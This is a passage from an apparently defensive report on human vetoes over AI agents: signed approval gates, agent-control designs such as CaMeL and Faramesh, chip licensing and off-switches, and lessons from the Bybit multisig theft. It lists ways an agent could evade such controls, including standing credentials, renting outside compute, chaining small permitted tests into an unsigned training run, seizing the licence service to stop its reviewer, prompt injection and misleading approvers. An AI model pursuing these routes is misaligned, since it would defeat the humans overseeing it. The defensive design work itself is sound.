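1. The agent submits a plan to the gate. Its account can submit plans but can't switch on processors for a training run.
2. The gate converts the plan to a standard format, so that the same request always has the same hash, and rejects anything it can't convert.
3. The approver reads the converted plan and signs it.
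4. The gate checks the signature, the expiry date and whether anyone has already used this approval.
5. The gate signs an order that names this plan and these 2,000 processors and is valid for five minutes.
6. The processors' start-up software checks the order with the gate's public key, and checks that the code and data match the hashes in the plan. The run starts.
7. The gate records the result. It would also have recorded a refusal.

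The approver's private key stays with the approver, and the gate's stays in the gate. The agent can safely carry the signed order to the processors, but it must not be able to replace the start-up software that checks the order. That software is now part of the trusted computing base.

The arrangement fails if the agent has its own credential that the processors accept. Companies often give software a service account with permanent permissions, and an agent that can act through such an account can ignore the gate's refusals. *Trusted Governance Architectures for Secure AI Agents* (2026), a white paper from the company ProvenRun also titled "AI Agents Should Not Hold Operational Authority", proposes separate trusted components that authorise requests and control the issuing of credentials.

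*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system built this way, called proof-derived authorization. The "proof" is a structured file of reasons for an action, not a mathematical proof. When an agent asks to shut down a cloud server, the system collects information about the server's traffic, owner and dependencies. Several independent evaluators judge the same file. If enough of them approve, a broker issues a credential for that one action on that one server, valid for five minutes. Just before the shutdown, it checks again that the server has no live traffic.

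He and Yu simulated 300 attempts to change the action, the target or the time after approval, and the broker refused them all. When they kept the approval step but removed the temporary credential, all 300 could go ahead. A standing credential covered 450 resources on average, while each temporary credential covered only one.

### What recent designs trust, block and record

Other designs place the check differently. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) has each tool reject any action that arrives without a signed approval for exactly that action. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a kernel that keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a person's own computer. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer between an agent and everything it uses.

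Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but can't use any tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a set of rules before each tool call. A hidden instruction in an email might change a value taken from that email, but it can't add a step to the plan.

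| Design | Trusted parts | Blocks | Only records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | Decision program; each tool's check for an approval | Actions without a matching approval | Each decision, with the rules and system state behind it | Prototype, tested on one machine |
| PunkGo | Kernel, hardware and anyone with root access | Log entries outside an agent's permissions or budget | What agents report having done | Built and tested; correctness assumed |
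| Proof-derived authorization | Evaluators, broker, record store, cloud credential service | Actions without enough approvals or outside the temporary credential | Requests, refusals and outcomes | Prototype, tested in simulation |
| AgentKernel | Registry, local kernel, operating system, AI classifiers | Actions that any applicable policy forbids | Differences between an agent's plan and what its tools did | Proposal, tests still to come |
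| CaMeL | User's request, planning model, interpreter | Added steps from untrusted data; tool calls that break its rules | Sources and permitted readers of data, which the rules also use | Built, tested on benchmarks |

Of these, Faramesh most resembles the gate. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call tools directly succeeded. When 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice, so a gate built this way would not let one approval start a hundred runs. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds.

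Fatmi's figure for "coverage" is harder to reconcile with these results. Coverage is 1 minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval. It was 0.9993 in normal operation, which taken literally means that about one attempt in 1,400 executed without valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but if the tools had refused those as well, coverage would have been exactly 1.

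PunkGo offers much weaker control than its description as a kernel suggests. The agent runs a command itself and then reports the result, and the kernel checks the report's format and adds it to the log. The kernel can refuse the entry but can't undo the command, and the log omits any command the agent doesn't report. Zhang calls the kernel "verified" when comparing it with other systems, but the paper assumes that the code is correct and gives only proof sketches, leaving machine-checked proofs to future work. PunkGo has no defence against someone with root access, which the cluster's agent may have. It also doesn't log requests that it rejects for exceeding an agent's permissions, although the company would want to know about an attempt to start an unsigned run.

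CaMeL has the best test results against hijacking. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. But CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this assumption as one of three gaps, along with manipulated outputs and side channels. In the cluster, CaMeL could stop a hidden message in a log file from redirecting the agent. If the planning model itself tried to start an unauthorised run, CaMeL's only defence would be its rules on individual tool calls.

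### Actions outside the monitored channel

None of these controls can stop an action that never reaches them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their whole security argument depends on the assumption that the agent has no other path to models, tools and storage, and they leave it to whoever installs the system to ensure this. Work by He and Yu relies on a similar assumption. To satisfy it in a cluster that has been running for years, the company would have to find every forgotten administrator password, maintenance queue and management controller.

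Putting the check at the processors, as in the trace above, makes this much easier. If the processors start a run only on the gate's signed order, a forgotten account is harmless unless it can change the start-up software or access the gate's key. The company can then concentrate on protecting those two things.

The gate doesn't help if the agent can get the same result somewhere else. An agent that can spend the company's money could rent processors from an outside provider, whose machines the gate doesn't control. The company would have to require approval for payments too, and probably for copying model weights out of the cluster.

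Messages between agents are another easily overlooked channel. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group, because one agent may treat something as an instruction even though another agent treated it as untrusted data. They also argue that, under mild assumptions, this gap exists in any hierarchy of CaMeL-protected agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately.

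On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The gap matters even at 0.2%, because an attacker who knew about it would target it. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was small for the strongest models.

### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the company lets the agent run tests on up to ten processors for an hour without a signature, because nobody wants to approve hundreds of tests by hand. The agent runs a test, saves the weights, and starts the next test from those weights. After a thousand tests it has used 10,000 processor-hours, as much as 2,000 processors would use in five hours. The agent has in effect completed a training run that nobody signed, even though every test was within the rules.

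CaMeL has this weakness because it judges each tool call when it happens. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of every state the plan could pass through, and a program called a model checker tests rules on every path. A rule for the cluster could be

**AG**(run starts from unsigned weights ⇒ run has a human signature)

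where **AG** means "on every path, at every step". If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model can try to repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

This would catch the thousand tests if the agent put them all in one plan. If it wrote a new plan each day, the gate would also need a record of earlier plans. It is simpler to keep a running total, as PunkGo does by giving each agent a budget. In one test, an agent with 100 units made six changes at 15 units each before the kernel refused the seventh. Only people can create new agents, and an agent that delegates work has to stay within its own remaining budget, so it can't get more by recruiting helpers. The company could similarly cap the total processor-hours of unsigned tests each month.

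A cap on total computing is probably better protection against large training runs than a rule that blocks particular sequences of actions. Large runs need a lot of computing however the agent divides them up, while a sequence rule catches only the combinations that somebody thought of. But the cap limits only computing, so it would do little against a harmful series of actions that use little of it, such as copying out a secret a few characters at a time.

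### Permitted but harmful

Two plans can use the same number of processors and the same kind of code and data in the same format, even though one trains a model to repair software flaws and the other trains it to exploit them. A rule about size or format would allow both or block both. Fatmi deliberately designed Faramesh not to judge whether a request is a good idea, because doing so would make decisions less predictable and harder to replay.

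Better information helps with some of this. He and Yu simulated 10,000 requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. A single check of the rules, with standing credentials, let 336 of the unsafe requests through because of outdated or missing information. Their full system blocked all 2,400 or referred them for further review, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. But He and Yu designed the unsafe requests themselves, using problems their system was built to detect, such as outdated records and protected targets. They say the result measures how well the system enforces its rules, not whether the rules are right.

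Narrow permissions also limit the damage from a bad approval. If the agent wrongly gets permission to shut down one server within five minutes, the company loses only that server. This works well for small, reversible actions but poorly for a training run, where a single approval may be all the agent needs to cause harm.

AgentKernel would use another AI model to check whether an action fits the user's goal and, in doubtful cases, would ask a person to confirm. A model can detect things that a fixed rule can't, but Zou and colleagues say nobody has yet established how well these classifiers would withstand attack. For the plans that matter most, the person who signs has to make the judgement, so the gate can be no better than their understanding of the plan.

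### Pressure to add features

Each of these replies makes the trusted component bigger. It needs a memory to count tests and a model checker to examine sequences. To judge whether a server is safe to shut down, it needs up-to-date records from other systems. The prototype by He and Yu has about 4,500 lines of code, including 550 for running the tests, and also depends on databases and several Amazon cloud services. By Heiser's rule, doubling the size of the gate would quadruple the effort needed to prove it correct.

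Zou and colleagues concede that AgentKernel's trusted computing base is large, that they have not minimised it, and that it includes AI classifiers. A design meant to constrain an AI model would then depend partly on other AI models, which nobody can prove correct. Zou and colleagues ask whether simpler checks could replace one of the classifiers. AgentKernel also relies on the operating system's kernel.

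Their design also contains a useful way to limit the problem. When several policies apply, AgentKernel permits only what all of them permit:

permitted actions = developer's list ∩ operator's list ∩ list for the current situation

The company could apply this to its gate by building a small core that releases processors only if there is a valid human signature and none of the added filters blocks the plan. The filters could be as large and complicated as the company likes, because a faulty filter could block a good plan but could not release a processor. Only the core would need a proof, as long as the filters run as separate programs that can't alter the core.

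Filters still refuse some sound plans. If five filters each wrongly refuse 2% of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse almost 10%. Engineers with a deadline will then ask for an override. He and Yu allow emergency requests under different approval rules, but these requests still need a justification file, a narrow credential that lasts two minutes, and a review afterwards. The gate's override should likewise always require the human signature.

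Moving the core's rules into a separate settings file would shorten the code but wouldn't shrink the trusted computing base, because anyone who can edit the file can change what needs approval. Attackers could exploit BootHole through an unsigned settings file, so a change to the gate's rules should need a human signature, just as a training run does.

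## Building a human veto into AI chips

In the cluster, software on the processors' host machines checks the gate's signed orders. An agent that replaced that software could start a run without a signed order. Several researchers have proposed moving the check into the AI chips, so that a chip stops computing unless people keep renewing its permission. If every provider used such chips, an agent that rented processors elsewhere would still need somebody's permission to use them.

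### A licence that runs out

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes that AI chips have a deadman's switch, like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding. The chip runs only while it has a valid licence, a signed message that permits a limited amount of use. People exercise their veto by not renewing the licence. Whoever controls a chip can easily defeat an off-switch that waits for a stop signal by blocking the signal, but blocking messages to a chip that needs a licence doesn't keep it running.

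A renewal takes four steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner forwards it to the authoriser, the person or organisation that issues licences.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops working.

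The nonce prevents anyone from using a licence twice, and the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. The agent could safely carry these messages, as with the gate's signed orders.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a veto takes effect. If a licence lasts three months and people change their minds the day after issuing it, the chip can run for almost three more months. If a licence allows a set number of operations, an operator could also leave chips idle and save their allowances for later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out this weakness in a similar design and suggests requiring usage reports. A licence with an expiry date would also address this, if the chip had a secure clock.

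Petrie and Aarne also propose that each licence specify the oldest firmware version it allows. Owners can ignore a Secure Boot revocation indefinitely, but a licensed chip would stop working if its owner ignored an update for too long.

### One supervisor or thousands of locks

The licence is useless if an attacker can disconnect the circuit that checks it. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls something essential, such as a switch that routes data. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

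Attackers normally need to find only one weakness, but Petrie argues that here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. This argument is convincing for physical attacks on individual blocks, but a design flaw shared by all the blocks could defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

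*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting the check in one place, a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. In this design, called FlexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds both the processor and the chip. Because the guarantee processor can examine the chip's data and instructions, it could require a licence only for large training runs, or a separate signature for each run. Requiring a signature for each run would amount to building the cluster's gate into every processor. FlexHEG devices could also be limited to proving how people had used them, which would give nobody a veto.

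A limit on large runs has to work across many chips, so each guarantee processor would keep a list of how many operations each chip had contributed. A single total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne also address small runs that add up to a large one. They would delay any unexplained data that enters the system, since it could be the saved result of an earlier run. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and more than two years.

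The enclosure might contain a fine electrical mesh whose properties change if someone cuts it. On detecting a change, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip, for example by blowing fuses throughout it. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. Cooling makes the enclosure difficult to build, because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts and an attacker could insert tools through air holes. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably break the best existing enclosures.

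In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sees a trade-off between the two designs. Petrie's blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip, while FlexHEG's enclosure is easier to strengthen but has a single point of failure. The enclosure matters most in a treaty between rival states. In the cluster, the agent would need a person to open the enclosure.

### What exists so far

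The closest thing to a working veto controls a model rather than a chip. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration that the institute, an AI-safety organisation, built with the company Mithril Security. A model's owner leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The owner can measure how much the borrower uses the model and can shut it down. The borrower can't remove the off-switch, but the demonstration doesn't stop them from running a different model on the same machine.

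The table shows how far each project had got when it published its work.

| Proposal | Built | Only on paper | Unsolved, according to its authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | No prototype | The whole chip design | Support from chipmakers; sending nonces out of isolated data centres; showing outsiders that the design and manufacturing are sound |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power use | The full guarantee processor and enclosure for AI chips | Security against states; automatic checks of complex rules; permanent limits on future rules |
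| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security | Open-source demonstration on Intel processors | Use by governments to lease advanced models to allies | Performance; certain hardware attacks |

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that Nvidia's protected computing did not yet work across several AI processors. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 such processors. This encryption helps with confidentiality and attestation but does not give humans a veto.

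Ansari's April 2026 survey lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. It calls training runs that need several parties' signatures "speculative". Licensing is more familiar. Under one proposal, an AI chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari compares this to a product that Intel already uses to sell access to processor features, but enforcing a licence against an owner who is determined to break it is unproven.

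*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG "conceptual" and recommends simpler offline licences in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add licences to existing chips, but these would depend on the chips' existing security. For new hardware, they estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but if a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

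### When the licence does not arrive

A licensed chip fails closed, meaning it stops whenever its licence is missing, whatever the reason. If this interrupts a training run, the main harm is lost time. But a hospital might use the same kind of chip to read scans, and a power company might use it to balance supply and demand. If a broken network connection stopped those chips, people could die even though nobody had chosen to use the veto.

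Longer licences reduce this risk but weaken the veto. Suppose each licence lasts seven days and every chip renews its licence daily. If the licence service breaks down, all the chips have at least six days left, which is probably enough time to repair the service or deliver licences by hand. But a dangerous system could also keep running for up to seven days after people stop renewing its licences.

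Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback that they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster or run programs that the authorities had permanently approved, so the hospital could keep reading scans. However, the authorities could not reliably force owners to fix a flaw in these fallback rules, and a permanently approved model might later turn out to be dangerous. Slowing the chip to 1% of its normal speed is simpler, but a two-second scan would take more than three minutes, and that delay may be too long for a power grid.

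The safest arrangement is probably to require licences only for large new training runs. FlexHEG could do this in principle. Petrie's off-switch would stop all use of a chip, although he mentions licences for particular workloads as future work. A veto limited to new training runs would not stop a dangerous model that was already in use. Hospitals and power companies that relied on such a model would need a way to work without it before anyone could safely shut it down.

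### If someone attacks or captures the licence service

Petrie considers both the loss and the theft of the authoriser's private key. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good, because the matching public key is built into their circuits and can't be replaced. A thief could cancel the veto by issuing unlimited licences, which would keep the chips running. Backups protect against loss but give thieves more copies to steal. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence.

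Someone could also take control of the service without breaking any of its technology. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, whatever the official arrangement. A government with the key could deny licences to a political opponent's company or to another country's hospitals.

An AI system might take control of the off-switch too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to prevent a misaligned AI from using an off-switch to shut down other AI activities. In the cluster, an agent that controlled the licence service could keep its own processors running and stop the ones that run the reviewer. By installing the switch, the company would have given the agent more power than it had before. The licence service therefore needs at least as much protection as the gate, and the agent should not run it.

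### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects the whole idea. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, explained this position in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips.

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that building kill switches or backdoors into chips creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so the harm could spread far beyond AI companies. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with a backdoor that let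 the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber says the backdoor's existence undermined users' confidence.

Parts of this argument don't apply to the proposals described here, which are published designs, not secret backdoors. Petrie's main design also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to steal, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers. But the point about a single failure is sound, since one authoriser's key could affect millions of chips. The permanent flaws in boot ROMs also support Reber's warning about putting such a control in hardware that nobody can repair.

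Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system to control computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They would reduce this risk by requiring several major states to approve every rule. Their original plan also included permanent limits on what future rules could demand, but they now doubt that early versions could have such limits, and they see little guarantee that the people in charge would agree to them. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets someone else disable their chips.

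Chips already sold are a more immediate problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any hardware-based system for a long transition period. Petrie and colleagues accept that somebody will always have access to some unlicensed chips, and that a country with its own factories could start making more. They therefore claim only that FlexHEG could govern the training runs that need the most computing. Chip licences could not replace the company's controls on the agent's spending, because the agent could still rent older processors.

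### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is mainly meant to find smuggled chips, though it sometimes comes up in the same debate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism has to help verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chips, and periodic audits would count. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a predictable inspection.

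Another option is for the chip to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Like attestation, the check fails if someone steals the chip's key.

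Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, well before off-switches. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

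A location check becomes a veto only if failing it makes the chip stop or slow down. Petrie and colleagues call this a location restriction, and warn that whoever runs the trusted servers could disable a chip by refusing to answer it.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the Senate Banking Committee's chair had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time.

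Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last needed to add the three bills. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of December 4, negotiators expected to release the combined text within days, but it was not yet law. The Chip Security Act's requirement applies to chips in foreign countries, so it would not cover a cluster in the United States.

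## Who holds the keys and what they see

All the designs so far leave one step to people, who must decide whether to give the signature that the gate checks. The fifth condition concerns this decision and requires that the people who hold the keys understand what they approve.

### Three meanings of "human-controlled"

"Human-controlled" can mean that a person is accountable for what a system does, holds the key, or understands the decision. A company can easily have one of these without the others. Its chief executive may answer to regulators for every training run without holding a key. A technician may hold a key and sign whatever arrives. A researcher may understand what is wrong with a plan but have no way to stop it.

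*The Human Root of Trust*, a February 2026 white paper, is about accountability. Its principle is "Every agent must trace to a human." It proposes a biometric check that the responsible person is a real and unique human, a device that keeps that person's key in hardware, and a check on every action the agent takes, followed by a signed receipt. The paper is a framework and leaves the detailed protocol to others.

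In the cluster, the company could use such receipts to find out whom to ask about a bad run. The biometric check would also make it harder for the agent to sign with a copied key. But a receipt doesn't show what the person thought they were authorising. If an approver signed forty plans in a day without reading them, all forty receipts would still be valid. The paper's check would block actions outside the limits the person had set, but that person may not have understood the limits either.

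### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The most public example of shared key-holding is in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check whether an answer is genuine. These checks lead back to a single root key for the whole internet. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates this key and uses it only to sign other keys. The company Verisign then uses those keys to sign the contents of the DNS root.

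ICANN keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device, and none of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. If both devices at a site fail, restoring the key from backup can require five of the seven shares of another secret, and outsiders hold those shares too.

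The officers have less direct control than their title suggests. Each officer's credential is a smart card kept in a locked box at the site, and the officer takes home only the key to the box. The policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344 and publishes it, so the protection comes from the locks, the guards and the number of people watching. One key holder explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the officers never handle the root key. ICANN's staff follow a script to do the signing, which is streamed live on video, and the officers witness each step.

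The ceremony includes a check on what the device is about to sign. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how Verisign sends its request a month or two ahead. At the ceremony, an offline laptop calculates the request's hash and displays it as 32 ordinary words. A Verisign representative reads out the words for the file Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the screen. If somebody had swapped the file in transit, the words would differ. When the words match, the people in the room can be confident that the request is Verisign's, though the check can't show that the request is sensible.

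ICANN switched to a new root key as planned at 14:00 UTC on October 11, 2026, and its *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. The root key had changed only once before, in October 2018. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, adds that ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected, and that it will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. People can therefore replace even a root that the whole internet relies on, but slowly, because the systems that check signatures need the new key before ICANN retires the old one.

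Spreading control has drawbacks. A failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days. The key holder also worries that both sites are in the United States, where the government could prevent foreign officers from attending. A single government decision could affect all seven officers, even though they come from separate organisations.

### Permissive action links

The US divides control of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks inside the weapons that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, many of which were at allied bases. The soldiers had the weapons but not the codes, so a rogue officer or an ally who seized a weapon could not simply use it. Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

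A separate rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon. Both protections apply to carrying out an order. Only the president can give the order, and no one else has to agree. These protections make unauthorised use very difficult but do little about an authorised order based on a false warning. The cluster's gate likewise protects against unsigned runs but not against runs signed by an approver whom the agent has misled.

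The locks can also prevent crews from carrying out a valid order. The US Navy left them off its submarine missiles for decades, partly because a submarine might lose contact with anyone who could send the code. The gate's designers have an easier choice because a training run that fails to start does little harm.

### Three keys out of five

Suppose the company gives keys to five approvers and the gate requires signatures from any three. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key, and the five chances are independent, the probability of getting at least three is

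10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

If three of five approvers must sign, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker gets enough keys is about 0.12%, or one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. If each approver also has an independent 5% chance of losing their key, there is a 0.12% chance that too few keys remain to approve anything. Requiring all five signatures would make it almost impossible to steal enough keys, but there would be a 23% chance that at least one key is lost and nothing can be approved.

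Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that compromises all five keys at once, such as a bad update to software that every approver uses. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. More keys would hardly help. If the company switched to nine approvers and required five signatures, the independent part of the risk would fall by a factor of about 35, to 0.003%. But the total would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%, because nearly all of it now comes from the shared cause.

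### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of the currency ether in a wallet that worked much like the cluster's gate. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that released money only with enough valid signatures. Bybit required three signatures, and according to Curvegrid (2025) there were six possible signers. The signers reviewed each transaction on a website run by Safe, the wallet's supplier, and signed it with hardware wallets, small devices that keep the private key off the computer.

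Early in February 2025, attackers tricked a Safe developer and took over his workstation. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they used the workstation to get into Safe's cloud account and worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, citing the forensic investigation, reports that they altered a file on the website on February 19. The change took effect only for a few chosen wallets, including Bybit's, so the site worked normally for everyone else.

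On February 21, 2025, three Bybit signers approved what looked like a routine transfer of about 13,000 ether from the company's storage wallet to its everyday wallet. Bybit made such transfers every two or three weeks. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) concludes that the signing website probably showed each signer the intended transfer but sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware wallet.

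The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, without transferring any ether. The signatures were valid for this exact transaction, so the old program carried it out. The attackers then emptied the wallet of more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether, in the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to that time. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, had signed last. About half an hour later, his chief financial officer phoned to tell him the ether was gone, according to a New York Times account in the Oman Observer.

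The attackers in the Bybit theft stole none of the signers' keys. They needed to compromise only one website, which every signer relied on. Investigators found the same altered file stored by the browsers of all three signers, and Bybit announced that two forensic firms had found no intrusion into its own systems. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had reported that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. That was a reasonable guess, because a three-signature rule is supposed to force a thief to compromise three signers separately.

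The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean state group. Zhou said that Bybit could cover its customers' losses. By March 20, the thieves had converted 86% of the ether to bitcoin, which is harder to trace. Safe changed its servers to reject any proposal whose signature does not match the transaction, but an attacker who controls the website could still change what it displays. According to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, Zhou admitted that Bybit had noticed compatibility problems with Safe's product months earlier and should have stopped using it.

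Bybit also shows that it isn't enough to require a signature for changes to the gate's rules, as for training runs. Bybit's wallet required signatures for rule changes, but a rule change could look like an ordinary transfer. The gate should make rule changes look very different from ordinary requests, and perhaps require more signatures or different signers for them.

### Seeing what you sign

Security engineers call the missing property a trusted path, a direct connection between a person and the trusted computing base that no other software can imitate or alter. The Orange Book required one in its higher classes. One example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, which the operating system reserves so that an ordinary program showing a fake login screen can't intercept it.

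For signatures, the corresponding requirement is "what you see is what you sign". The device must sign exactly what it displays, and display it in a form the signer can understand. A hardware wallet with its own screen is meant to provide this even if an attacker controls the computer.

Zhou had such a device. According to CriptoNoticias, he told viewers of a live broadcast that he had checked that the web address was Safe's and then looked at his hardware wallet. It displayed a block of code without a clear destination, and he did not check the code in full detail. The screen may well have been accurate, but it did not show him what the transaction would do.

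An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM says the signers approved the transaction without verifying it on the device. The criticism is fair, but more care might not have helped. Rivas and colleagues recreated the two signature requests and found them similar and hard to read. The most important difference was one field that had changed from 0 to 1, which would make the wallet run another program's code as its own instead of making a plain transfer. Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, because Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction on January 14.

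Rivas and colleagues also blame the wallet's design. Bybit needed only simple transfers, but its wallet could run arbitrary code, which can't be summarised on a small screen. A wallet limited to simple transfers could have displayed "send this amount to this address", and the attackers' transaction would have been impossible. Keeping the trusted component small therefore helps people understand what they approve, as well as making the component easier to prove correct.

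The gate's plans are only partly readable in this sense. A separate signing device could clearly display "2,000 processors, six days", but it would have to identify the code and data by their hashes, which mean nothing to the approver. The company could borrow from the DNS ceremony and have an engineer who has reviewed the code read out its hash from an independent copy. If that hash matched the one on the device, the approver would know that the plan contains the reviewed code, but would still depend on the engineer's judgement of what that code does.

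### Approval fatigue

Even a perfect display doesn't help someone who has stopped reading it. People who have to approve many harmless requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which engineers call approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

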